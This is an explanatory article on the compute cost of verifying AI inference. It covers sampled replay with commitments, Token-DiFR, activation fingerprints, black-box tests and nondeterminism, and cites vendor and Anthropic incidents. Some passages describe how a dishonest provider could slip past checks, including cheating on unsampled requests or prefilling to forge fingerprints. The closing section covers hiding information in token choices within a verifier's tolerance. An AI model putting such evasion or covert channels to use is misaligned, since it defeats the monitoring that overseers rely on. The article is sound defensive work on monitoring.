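# The computational cost of verifying AI inference, and how efficiency gains and encrypted data affect its use

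## What inference verification checks and how its cost is counted

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Inference verification checks claims about how an AI system ran. The claim may be that outputs came from the model, software and settings the operator declared, or that a data centre runs only the workloads its owner reports. Companies that sell access to models, their customers and, in some proposals, rival governments all have reasons to want such checks. Whether they adopt them depends largely on how much computation the checks add, since a widely used model already occupies a great deal of hardware.

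A language model reads and writes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The arithmetic per token is roughly the same in both phases, but decode leaves much of a graphics processor (GPU) idle. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode. Once the answer exists, a verifier can run the prompt and answer through the model together as one long prefill, at this higher throughput.

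The provider runs the model and must show that it ran as declared. The verifier, which may be a customer, an auditor or another state, checks that claim. Some papers call the provider the "prover". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses this term and points out that under some treaties each state would be both prover and verifier at once.

### Four questions a check can answer

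Verification can check whether the provider ran the model and configuration it declared. Karvonen and colleagues define a full declaration as covering the model's architecture and weights, its numerical precision, the settings that control how randomly it picks tokens, and the seed of the random number generator. A provider can save money by departing from this declaration. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions two ways to do so that are hard to see from outside. The provider can serve a smaller model than the one it advertised, or it can quantize the model more aggressively, which means storing its weights with fewer bits.

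*Is all the work declared?* A data centre's operator could answer every declared request honestly and use its spare chips to train a model it never reports. Checking the honest answers more carefully would not expose this training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats undeclared computing as a separate problem from the compliance of declared computing, and divides the undeclared problem into accounting for known data centres and searching for hidden ones.

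Verification can also check whether the content is permitted, because the right model with the right settings can still give someone instructions for a weapon. For this, the verifier needs something that reads the text, usually a content classifier. This is a smaller model or probe that reads the monitored model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags prohibited material.

A verifier can check whether anyone altered the request or the answer on the way. Software between the user and the model can change what the model receives. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. One lowered the default reasoning effort. Another had a bug that, once a conversation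 had sat idle for an hour, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from it. The third added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. The inference layer was unaffected, so a verifier who re-ran the requests that reached the model would have found nothing wrong. To catch this kind of fault, the check has to link what the user sent to what the model received.

### Two documented failures

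Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so any cloud vendor can download them and sell access. Users soon noticed that the models behaved differently across vendors, especially in tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something. Karvonen and colleagues cite vendors that reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation.

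Some of the disagreement in that range is expected, because sampling is random and even the official service does not fully agree with itself. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends a vendor 4,000 requests and scores how well the vendor's model agrees with the official service about when to call a tool. In repeated runs, the official service's agreement with itself averaged 76% for the K2 Thinking model and 84% for K2 0905, and Moonshot accepts scores above 73% and 80% respectively. In the results of 15 November 2025, NovitaAI narrowly missed the threshold for K2 Thinking with 72.22%. Nebius's 50.6% on K2 0905 is much harder to attribute to chance, since its deployment called tools 644 times, against 1,274 for the official service. The similarity score also does not measure whether tool calls are correctly formatted. The vendor Together passed on similarity for K2 0905, but only 72% of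 its calls were correctly formatted.

These vendors were not necessarily cheating. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the developers of the popular open-source inference engine vLLM, links failed tool calls to outdated chat templates, the files that turn a conversation into model input. Moonshot's later post, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores reported by users to misused sampling settings, though it also reports that differences between vendors are widespread.

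The Anthropic case happened inside a single company. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted token generation, and a compiler bug disrupted the selection of the most likely tokens on Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Karvonen and colleagues treat the last two as one bug, but Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the stray Thai and Chinese characters in English answers to the misconfiguration. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the longest fault from 5 August to 4 September and says that users' complaints helped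 isolate the bugs.

In *Anthropic* (2025), a blog post on the affair, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's two reasons why its tests missed the faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the evaluations still looked fine, and privacy controls kept engineers from reading the conversations in which the faults showed. The company had a strong motive to find the problem and full control of its servers, but its own choice to restrict access to that data still slowed it down.

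### Hashes and commitments

Most checks happen after the inference has run, so the verifier needs to know that the provider has not changed its records since. A hash function makes this possible with little computation. It turns any amount of data into a short string, often 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the data produces an unrelated string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same one. A provider that hands over the hash of a record commits to that record, which it can keep private but can no longer replace with a different one. For large data, a provider can use a Merkle tree, which hashes the data in pieces and then hashes the hashes until one remains. The provider can later reveal one piece and show that it belonged to the whole. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, notes that the provider need not keep all of a model's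 intermediate values, because one hash of the last layer's values at the last token can act as a fingerprint of the computation that led to them. A provider can still commit to a false record, so the verifier also has to recompute part of the work or demand a proof of it.

### The overhead ratio

The cost of a check is easiest to judge against the cost of the thing it checks:

**overhead ratio = (extra provider compute + verifier compute) / (compute of the monitored model without checking)**

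The numerator includes both parties' compute because a scheme could otherwise appear to add no compute when it has only shifted work from one party to the other. The table compares overheads of 0.5% and 72 times for a hypothetical monitored model that uses 1,000 GPU-hours.

| | Overhead of 0.5% | Overhead of 72 times |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead ratio | 0.005 | 72 |
| As a percentage | 0.5% | 7,200% |
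| Extra GPU-hours | 5 | 72,000 |
| Total GPU-hours | 1,005 | 73,000 |

The heavier check requires 14,400 times as much computation as the lighter one, which is hard to see when one paper reports a percentage and another a multiple. Multiples can also be misread. "72 times as long" describes the total time, so the extra time is 71 times the original. Confusing the two hardly matters at that size, but a reader who mistakes a total of 1.05 times for the overhead will think the overhead is 105% when it is 5%.

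The overhead ratio leaves out some of what verification requires, such as bandwidth. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that fingerprints of a model's internal state take 5–20 bytes per token, which at two trillion tokens a day would come to 10–40 terabytes. Designers can also reduce compute by using more bandwidth. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its own protocol with zkLLM, a system for zero-knowledge proofs (cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct, which reveal none of its secret data). For a model with 7 billion parameters, zkLLM needed 388 seconds and produced a proof of 183 kilobytes. The new protocol committed to the computation in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proof is about 3.4 megabytes and its guarantee rests on weaker assumptions. The overhead ratio alone would favor the new protocol by a factor of tens of thousands.

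Setup, storage and memory also count, as does delay if a customer must wait for the proof before acting on the answer. Xia and colleagues measured a one-off setup of 295–460 seconds for DeepProve, another proof system, compared with 270 seconds to prove a 64-token input. DeepProve also needed 60 gigabytes of ordinary server memory for that input and 260 gigabytes for one of 1,024 tokens. The model had 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

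When states verify each other's inference, buildings and people may well cost more than the computing. Baker and colleagues list small trusted clusters that both sides can physically secure, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and interviews with staff. One scheme that Harack and colleagues consider feasible within a few years requires purpose-built verification hardware in data centres, plus a data centre that both sides have verified.

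### How published figures mislead

The largest discrepancy comes from confusion over which unit a figure applies to. In zkLLM, proving one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues, following an earlier paper, read this as the time per token, which gives 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. Xia and colleagues read it as the time for a pass over 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token, which gives about 13 minutes for the same answer. The first reading holds only if the provider proves a fresh pass for every new token. One proof over the finished text covers all its positions, so the second reading is a better guide to the time a sensible provider would need.

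Sampling keeps the total overhead of verification low, even though checking each sampled request takes about as much computation as serving it did. Cankaya estimates the operations in a forward pass as twice the number of active parameters (those the model uses for a given token) times the number of tokens. In late 2025, an average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 output tokens. Re-running 3,200 such requests means processing 19 million tokens. About two trillion tokens pass through OpenRouter every day, so the overhead is roughly 0.00001, or 0.001%. It is this small because the verifier skips nearly all requests. The sample size depends on how much confidence the verifier wants and hardly at all on the traffic, so a provider with two billion tokens a day would face an overhead of about 1% for the same confidence.

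The relative overhead of any fixed test also depends on how much inference runs between checks. Moonshot's full check of a vendor uses two eight-GPU servers for about 15 hours, or about 240 GPU-hours. That equals 24% of the compute for a deployment that uses 1,000 GPU-hours between checks, but only 0.024% for one that uses a million.

By Cankaya's formula, re-running a whole request takes exactly as many operations as serving it did, but it takes less GPU time because the verifier can prefill the tokens that were originally decoded. If decoding a token takes three to five times as much GPU time as prefilling one, serving the average OpenRouter request takes as much GPU time as prefilling 7,200–8,400 tokens, while the verifier prefills only 6,000. The check then takes 71–83% of the original GPU time, and the saving is larger for requests with short prompts and long answers.

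Baselines need the most scrutiny. *NanoZK* (2026) notes that papers typically compare a key proving step on GPUs with the same step on a single-threaded CPU. The advertised speed-up of 15–30 times shrinks substantially against the 32-thread baseline that *NanoZK* uses. Results for the same prover also vary. Xia and colleagues needed 47.8 seconds per layer to run zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model at 2,048 tokens. That extrapolates to 25.5 minutes for all 32 layers, about four times the 388 seconds in *Towards Verifiable AI*.

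The plain computation time used as the denominator can also be wrong. According to Xia and colleagues, proving that one layer takes 249 times as long as the plain computation, which implies a plain time of about 0.19 seconds. But by the formula above, a single layer takes under a trillion operations, which the A100 GPU they used would finish in a few milliseconds. The entire model would need closer to 0.19 seconds. If the baseline did cover all 32 layers, the like-for-like multiple would be near 8,000, which is more consistent with their figures of 5,000 to 11,000 times for proving a fine-tuning step.

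## Re-running a sample of outputs

A verifier can check an answer by running the declared model again on the same prompt and testing whether the answer is consistent with the model's output. Researchers call this replay. Replaying every request would take a large share of the compute used to serve them, so practical schemes replay only a sample, and much of their design aims to make a small sample informative about all the traffic.

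*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can check its own servers for tampering. A gateway logs every prompt and answer, along with the model version, the code version and the random seed. A separate verification server re-runs a random subset on a trusted copy of the model, and the security team investigates large discrepancies. This server does not have to answer customers quickly, so the company can isolate it, even from every network. The scheme assumes that nobody can alter the log, that every outgoing answer has a matching prompt, and that nobody on the serving side can predict which requests will be re-run.

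A verifier from outside the company has no reason to trust the company's log. With commitments, the procedure becomes:

1. The provider records each request's prompt, answer, settings and seed, and hands over a hash of the record.
2. Once the hashes are in, the verifier picks some records at random.
3. The provider reveals those records, and the verifier checks them against the hashes.
4. The verifier feeds each prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the declared model in one prefill pass. This gives the model's prediction at every position of the answer.
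5. The verifier scores how well the answer fits the predictions and compares the score with those of honest runs.

The order of steps 1 and 2 matters most, because a provider that knew the sample in advance could serve those requests honestly and cheat on the rest. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) calls the procedure "commit-then-sample" and proves that it is binding, meaning a provider cannot later open its commitment to different values, and unpredictable, meaning nobody can work out the sample before committing. The system is for networks of GPUs that belong to strangers, so it computes the random choice from a hash of everyone's commitments.

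Other schemes get their randomness from other sources. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which applies the same order of steps to fine-tuning, specifies a public beacon (a published stream of random numbers), although the tested version generated the numbers locally after the records were sealed. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), network taps hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and the verifier can later challenge any stored hash at its own pace. The provider has to keep the underlying data for as long as a challenge is possible.

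Replay also requires the model's weights. Developers can replay their own traffic, and anyone can replay outputs from an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model need the developer's help.

### The price of one replay

A replay takes less GPU time than the original because the verifier can prefill tokens that the provider had to decode. Decoding is slow because the GPU must reread the model's weights from memory for every new token, whereas in prefill it reads them once for many tokens. *LLM-42* (2026), which describes a system for making inference repeatable, measures this effect directly. A checking pass took up to 0.75 milliseconds per token over a small window of tokens and 0.05 milliseconds over 512 tokens, a fifteenth as long.

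Busy servers narrow the gap by decoding many users' requests together, so estimates of its size vary. Karvonen and colleagues put it at three to five times, and Rinberg and colleagues at three to ten times. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) gives "up to 100×", but takes this figure from earlier work on serving systems.

The lowest published estimate of verification compute, about 1% of inference, comes from Wang and colleagues, but their own figures don't support it well. Their formula divides prompt length by the combined length of prompt and answer, which gives 80% for their test request of 512 prompt tokens and 128 output tokens. Their measurements, which are more useful, put the verifiers' prefill at 33 milliseconds and inference at 1,278, a ratio of 2.6%. But 1,278 milliseconds for 128 tokens is about 10 milliseconds per token, which suggests that the GPU served one request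 at a time. The 33 milliseconds is also elapsed time for verifiers working in parallel, so their combined GPU time may be higher.

In a more cautious example, decoding a token takes 1 unit of compute and prefilling one takes 0.25. Serving a request with 1,000 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens then takes 250 + 500 = 750 units. Replaying it means prefilling all 1,500 tokens, which takes 375 units, or half as much. If the verifier replays 1% of such requests, the overhead is 0.5%.

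The result depends on the shape of the request:

| Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Units to serve | Units to replay | Overhead if the verifier replays 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 750 | 375 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,700 | 2,550 | 0.94% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 5,050 | 1,300 | 0.26% |

With very long prompts, a replay takes nearly as much compute as serving, and it can take more if the provider caches processed prompts. These figures exclude the provider's work of hashing text and writing a log, which takes very little compute.

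### How many samples are enough

Suppose a provider misreports a fraction *p* of its records. One randomly chosen record is honest with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independently chosen records are all honest with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The verifier therefore finds at least one misreported record with probability

**1 − (1 − *p*)^*k***

Cankaya and colleagues consider a provider that misreports 0.1% of records and a verifier that checks 3,200. The chance that all 3,200 are accurate is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the verifier catches the provider with 96% probability. This probability does not depend on the total number of records, so the same sample size works for any amount of traffic.

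The violation rate matters a great deal, however. For small *p*, the number of samples needed for 95% confidence is about 3/*p*:

| Share of records misreported | Chance that 3,200 samples find one | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.99% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 27% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | 300,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |

At a large service, even a tiny share can be many requests. The two trillion tokens a day that pass through OpenRouter are roughly 330 million average-sized requests. If 1,000 of them were misreported each day, sampling 3,200 requests a day would have about a 1% daily chance of finding one. Persistent violations are eventually found because the samples add up, and here the chance of detection would reach about 62% after 100 days. But if the violation is a single answer that helps someone build a weapon, random sampling will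 almost certainly miss it, so the verifier has to screen all the traffic.

Replaying 1% of a large service's traffic is more than enough to detect common violations. If a provider handles a million requests a day, replaying 10,000 of them gives a 95% chance of detecting misreporting on the first day, even if it affects only 0.03% of requests. In the example above, this still adds only 0.5% to the compute.

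The formula also assumes a perfect test. If the test detects only half of the misreported records, the verifier needs twice as many samples. False alarms are usually a bigger problem. If 0.1% of records are misreported, 3,200 samples would produce about three real detections, but a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest records would add about 32 false alarms. The formula doesn't cover work that never entered the records, such as an undeclared training run.

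If a provider cheats on every request, for example by serving a quantized model to all its customers, the verifier can use any request to test for it. The amount of text it needs depends on how clearly it can tell the wrong model's output from the right one's.

### Scoring an answer against a known seed

A replay can be scored by the number of tokens that differ from the original. Some tokens differ even in honest runs, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and the load on the server. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest output from four models with the original random seeds. Only 0.40–1.75% of tokens differed, but 41–87% of responses contained at least one such token, so an alarm triggered by any difference would flag that share of honest responses.

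Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, measures how large each difference is. It relies on the way many inference engines, including vLLM, choose tokens. For each position in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number, the logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. In Gumbel-Max sampling, the engine draws a random number for every token from a distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and picks the token with the highest total of

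**logit + temperature × noise**

This selects each token with exactly the probability that the model and the temperature setting give it. The noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, which always produces the same numbers from the same seed. A verifier that knows the seed can therefore recreate the noise, add it to its own logits and work out which token the provider should have picked. The score for the position is

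**(highest total for any token) − (total for the token the provider sent)**

Here is an invented example at a temperature of 1:

| Token | Verifier's logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider sent this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.00 | 0.50 | 8.50 | 0 |
| B | 7.20 | 1.28 | 8.48 | 0.02 |
| C | 5.00 | 0.10 | 5.10 | 3.40 |

The verifier expects token A. If the provider sent B, a rounding difference of just over 0.02 would explain the mismatch. If the provider sent C, a different model, setting or seed is a much better explanation than rounding.

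Providers often restrict sampling to a shortlist of the likeliest tokens. If the provider's token is missing from the verifier's shortlist, its score is infinite, and one such score makes the average infinite too. Karvonen and colleagues therefore clip the scores, replacing any above a ceiling with the ceiling, which they set from the scores of honest runs. Clipping at the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for detecting quantization, while the 99.999th was better for rare bugs, because the evidence for them is in the few extreme scores. A well-chosen ceiling could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

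The verifier then averages the clipped scores over a batch of tokens and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, it generates text on trusted hardware with the declared settings, replays that text and records how high the averages go. It has to decide which hardware and software to accept, and each addition raises the noise it must tolerate. A simpler option is to take one reference setup, measure the noise from a small change the verifier would accept, and treat anything noisier as a violation.

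At a temperature of zero the noise term vanishes, so the verifier needs no seed. A verifier can therefore easily spot-check a provider today, but only on requests at that temperature, and a dishonest provider could treat those requests better than the rest. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the provider to accept seeds from its customers and to use a sampling procedure the verifier can reproduce, both of which vLLM supports.

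### What Token-DiFR found and missed

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. For each configuration, they generated up to 512 tokens per prompt for 2,000 prompts. The honest configurations varied the GPU type (Nvidia's A100 or H200), the number of GPUs and the inference software. The faulty ones had 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit, an 8-bit cache for the values the model stores about earlier tokens, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. Two more simulated a bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the model's top candidates.

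The paper's main result is that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the verifier, though some honest setups fell below that. The two 8-billion-parameter models matched on about 99% of tokens in every honest setup. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched on about 99.9% when both sides used the same H200 setup, 97% when the provider used an A100, and 95% when the inference software differed. Faulty configurations also match most of the time. With 4-bit weights, 92–93% of tokens still matched, and with the wrong seed 76–85% did, because the next token in ordinary text is often easy to predict. A single matching token is therefore weak evidence of a correct configuration, and the verifier has to check hundreds or thousands.

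The main measure was AUC, the probability that a random batch from the faulty configuration scores higher than a random honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For 4-bit weights on Qwen3-30B-A3B, AUC was 0.978 with 100 tokens and 0.9993 with 300. A verifier that may accuse an honest provider at most 1% of the time needs more text. AUC computed only over thresholds that meet this limit, and put on the same scale, was 0.79 with 100 tokens, 0.977 with 300 and 1.0 with 1,000. The 8-bit cache is a subtler change and took about 10,000 tokens to reach 1.0, which is only around 20 answers of 500 tokens.

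The temperature change was much harder to detect on this model. When the honest group included both A100 and H200 GPUs, even 10,000 tokens gave an AUC of only 0.77, and under the 1% limit the detector was no better than chance. This was because an honest A100 looked more suspicious (average score 0.02) than an H200 with the wrong temperature (less than 0.005). When the provider and verifier used the same H200 setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

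Cross-entropy, a simpler score, did detect the temperature change across GPUs. It measures how unlikely the provider's tokens are according to the verifier's model and doesn't require a seed. At a higher temperature, the provider's model picks unlikely tokens more often, which raises the average cross-entropy. But cross-entropy needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect some faults, such as quantization, and a provider can adjust its settings until a cheaper model produces the right average. Token-DiFR still worked in tests of this manipulation. Computing both scores from the same replay adds almost no computation, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several detectors side by side.

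They also audited five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using about half a million tokens from each at a temperature of zero. Groq's scores were consistent with the nearly full precision it advertised, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with its advertised 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. An older chat template with a different system prompt probably explains much of the gap for Cerebras and DeepInfra. Replay can show that a provider departs from the verifier's reference, but finding out why, or whether the answers are worse, takes further work.

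Continuous monitoring makes false alarms a problem again, because even a rare error will eventually occur if the verifier keeps checking. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address this by keeping a running total of evidence, which rises when responses show large mismatches more often than honest ones did during calibration, and falls otherwise. The verifier raises an alarm when the total reaches 200, a threshold that keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. In simulated streams of 250 honest responses, this method raised no alarms, while an earlier rule that raised one at any single highly suspicious token did so in at least 98% of the streams. The 1% guarantee holds only while the mix of prompts, the model and the serving software stay as they were during calibration. The method also sometimes missed deviations small enough to pass for rounding noise.

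### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Two slightly different computations usually produce the same token, so comparing tokens often misses differences that would show up in the model's internal values. In fingerprinting schemes, the provider sends a compressed version of some of these values with each answer, and the verifier recomputes them during replay.

TOPLOC uses the values in the model's last layer. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values, which rounding disturbs least, and encodes them in a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. Storing all the values for the same 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 8B. In tests by Ong and colleagues, TOPLOC accepted every honest run across different GPUs and software, and rejected every run with a different model or an altered system prompt. It also detected 16-bit computation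 passed off as 32-bit. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was small, though, which is a weakness because a provider that wants to save money is likely to substitute 8-bit for 16-bit.

Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the layer's values by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. This shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between different sets of values. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens, where Token-DiFR needed about 300. On matching hardware, it needed about 0.3 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.6 for TOPLOC. With an A100 provider and an H200 verifier, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

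*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) presents a method from the company Inference.net that needs no access to the model's layers. The provider returns the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Many inference engines already offer these probabilities, which compress to 25–31 bytes per token. The verifier recomputes them at 10 random positions and compares the two sets with a statistical test. The test gives a value near 1 when the sets agree, and the verifier accepts anything above 0.95. Honest operators of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored above 0.999, an 8-bit version scored about 0.15 and a 1-billion-parameter model scored about 0.006. Verification took 0.98 seconds. The model must process all the text before a token to predict it, so the verifier still has to do most of the prefill, although Singh calls the computation negligible because it covers only 10 tokens.

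| Method | Extra data per token | Text needed in the published tests | Checks how tokens were picked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | None | About 300 tokens for 4-bit weights | Yes, with a shared seed |
| Activation-DiFR | About 0.3–7 bytes for an 8-bit cache | 2 tokens for 4-bit weights | No |
| TOPLOC | About 8 bytes | One fingerprint per 32 tokens | No |
| LOGIC | 25–31 bytes | 10 sampled positions | No |

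The last column shows the main limitation of fingerprints. A correct fingerprint proves that someone ran the declared model over the text, but the text could have come from anywhere, including a cheaper model. In tests, Activation-DiFR detected a wrong seed or temperature no better than chance when false alarms had to stay under 1%. LOGIC appears to share the limitation, because a provider can compute its probabilities for any finished text, just as it can compute TOPLOC's values. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the limitation to both methods. Singh claims that LOGIC avoids it by sampling positions from the answer, while TOPLOC covers only the prompt, but TOPLOC also takes fingerprints throughout the answer.

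How much this matters depends on what cheating would save. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider with a degraded model would still have to run the correct one to produce valid fingerprints, and so would use the compute it wanted to save. But it could run the correct model as a prefill, which in the 750-unit example takes 375 units plus whatever the cheaper model uses. Fingerprints therefore reduce the incentive to cheat but don't remove it. They work best alongside Token-DiFR, which checks whether the tokens are the ones the seed should produce.

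### Checking part of the computation

Several methods from 2026 avoid a full replay, usually by making the provider record more.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) covers proprietary models. The provider records data at the boundaries between blocks of the model's layers, and the client chooses which blocks to check. Checking a request takes 5–30 seconds. Recording adds around 10% to response times in the best configurations and uses 1–5 megabytes of storage per request. If the GPU is busy during the added time, the overhead is about 20 times that of the 1% replay example, and it applies to every request, checked or not. At 330 million requests a day, the records would take up between 330 terabytes and 1.7 petabytes each day.

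In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends queries that look like those of an ordinary user. The server commits to its logits with every answer, without knowing which answers it will have to justify with a proof. Logging takes about 1 kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, which the paper treats as negligible. That is reasonable for compute, but at two trillion tokens a day, the server would have to store two petabytes of new data each day and keep it for as long as the auditor may still ask for it.

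*TensorCommitments* (2026) replaces the replay with short proofs about committed internal values. It reports a computational overhead of 0.97% for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier on a model with 13 billion parameters. The total of about 1.1% is roughly twice the total for the 1% replay example, but the provider does most of the extra computation, which suits customers without their own GPU.

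The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes further and checks individual values. The client picks a random value in the output layer, checks it against the values that feed into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats this back to the input. It starts at the output because most of a computation can be consistent even when the final output is wrong, so recomputing one value picked at random from anywhere in the model would be a poor test. Each check follows only one path through the model.

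### Tests that need no cooperation

The methods above all need something from the provider, even if it is just a seed. Black-box tests need only the answers any customer can get. They check whether an API's answers follow the same statistical distribution as those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao and colleagues collected many answers from each source and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. They found that 11 of the 31 commercial Llama services they examined did not match the reference weights, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026).

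Such tests can take far more compute than replay. The Rank-based Uniformity Test by Zhu and colleagues draws one answer from the API and typically 100 from the reference model, then checks where the API's answer ranks among them. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and answers of 500, generating the 100 reference answers takes about 50,250 of the units used above, even if they share one prefill of the prompt, while a replay takes 375. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test also failed to reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, while Token-DiFR reliably distinguished them within a few thousand tokens.

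Black-box results also vary widely between models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a simple classifier of character sequences to the answers Gao and colleagues had published. The classifier separated 8-bit from 16-bit versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On the 8-billion-parameter version, it scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

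## Making inference exactly repeatable

Replay would be much simpler if an honest provider and the verifier always computed exactly the same numbers. The verifier could then compare two hashes, and any mismatch would mean that the provider's declaration was wrong. But the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt even with every setting fixed, so methods such as Token-DiFR have to tolerate small differences. A provider can remove these differences by running software that always adds numbers in the same order, or it can run ordinary software and record whatever determined the order.

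### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. The usual 64-bit format holds about 16 significant digits. In this format, adding 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20 can give two different results:

- (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0, because 10^20 + 0.1 has 22 digits and the computer rounds it to 10^20.
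- 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1, because the large numbers cancel first.

Rounding errors in a language model are usually much smaller, but the model performs billions of additions for every token, mostly on 16-bit numbers with only two or three significant digits.

Inference results vary mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size varies with it, according to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes from Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Many programmers blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order. Horace He and colleagues tested this explanation in the post by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and got the same result every time, down to the last bit.

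A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how batch size can change the result of a sum of four numbers, a + b + c + d. If the request is alone in its batch, the GPU has idle processors, so it computes a + b on one and c + d on another, then adds the two results. If the batch holds four requests, each processor gets a whole request and adds the four numbers in sequence. Both orders are valid, but they can round differently, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

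When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the likeliest token. The runs produced 80 different outputs. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's guide to the experiment, puts the match rate at 100% once the server used kernels that add in a fixed order. (A kernel is a small GPU program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication.)

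Most of these differences change the wording but not the conclusion. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 1,319 school maths problems under three loads. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33.

Several factors besides batch size can change the results. Cankaya found that the numerical format has the largest effect, followed by the software for the attention operation and then the type of GPU. Batch size and the way the provider splits the model across GPUs have smaller effects. The model's internal values also shifted by 1–5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) found that an A100 and an H100 never produced bit-identical results in their tests, although the logits differed by only about one part in ten million.

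GPU additions rarely happen in a truly random order. Some kernels let many GPU threads add to the same total as soon as each is ready, so the order depends on timing. Cankaya found this only in certain kernels that unpack weights stored as integers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the only model affected as served. Qwen3-8B was repeatable with one of the two kernels used to unpack its compressed weights, but not with the other.

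### What a tolerance lets through

If a verifier accepts small deviations, a dishonest provider can sometimes choose between several acceptable tokens and hide information in a series of such choices. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues bounded this hidden information below 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, using a replay check with a known seed and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The model's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so a token can carry at most log2(151,936), or about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is just under 0.1 bit per token.

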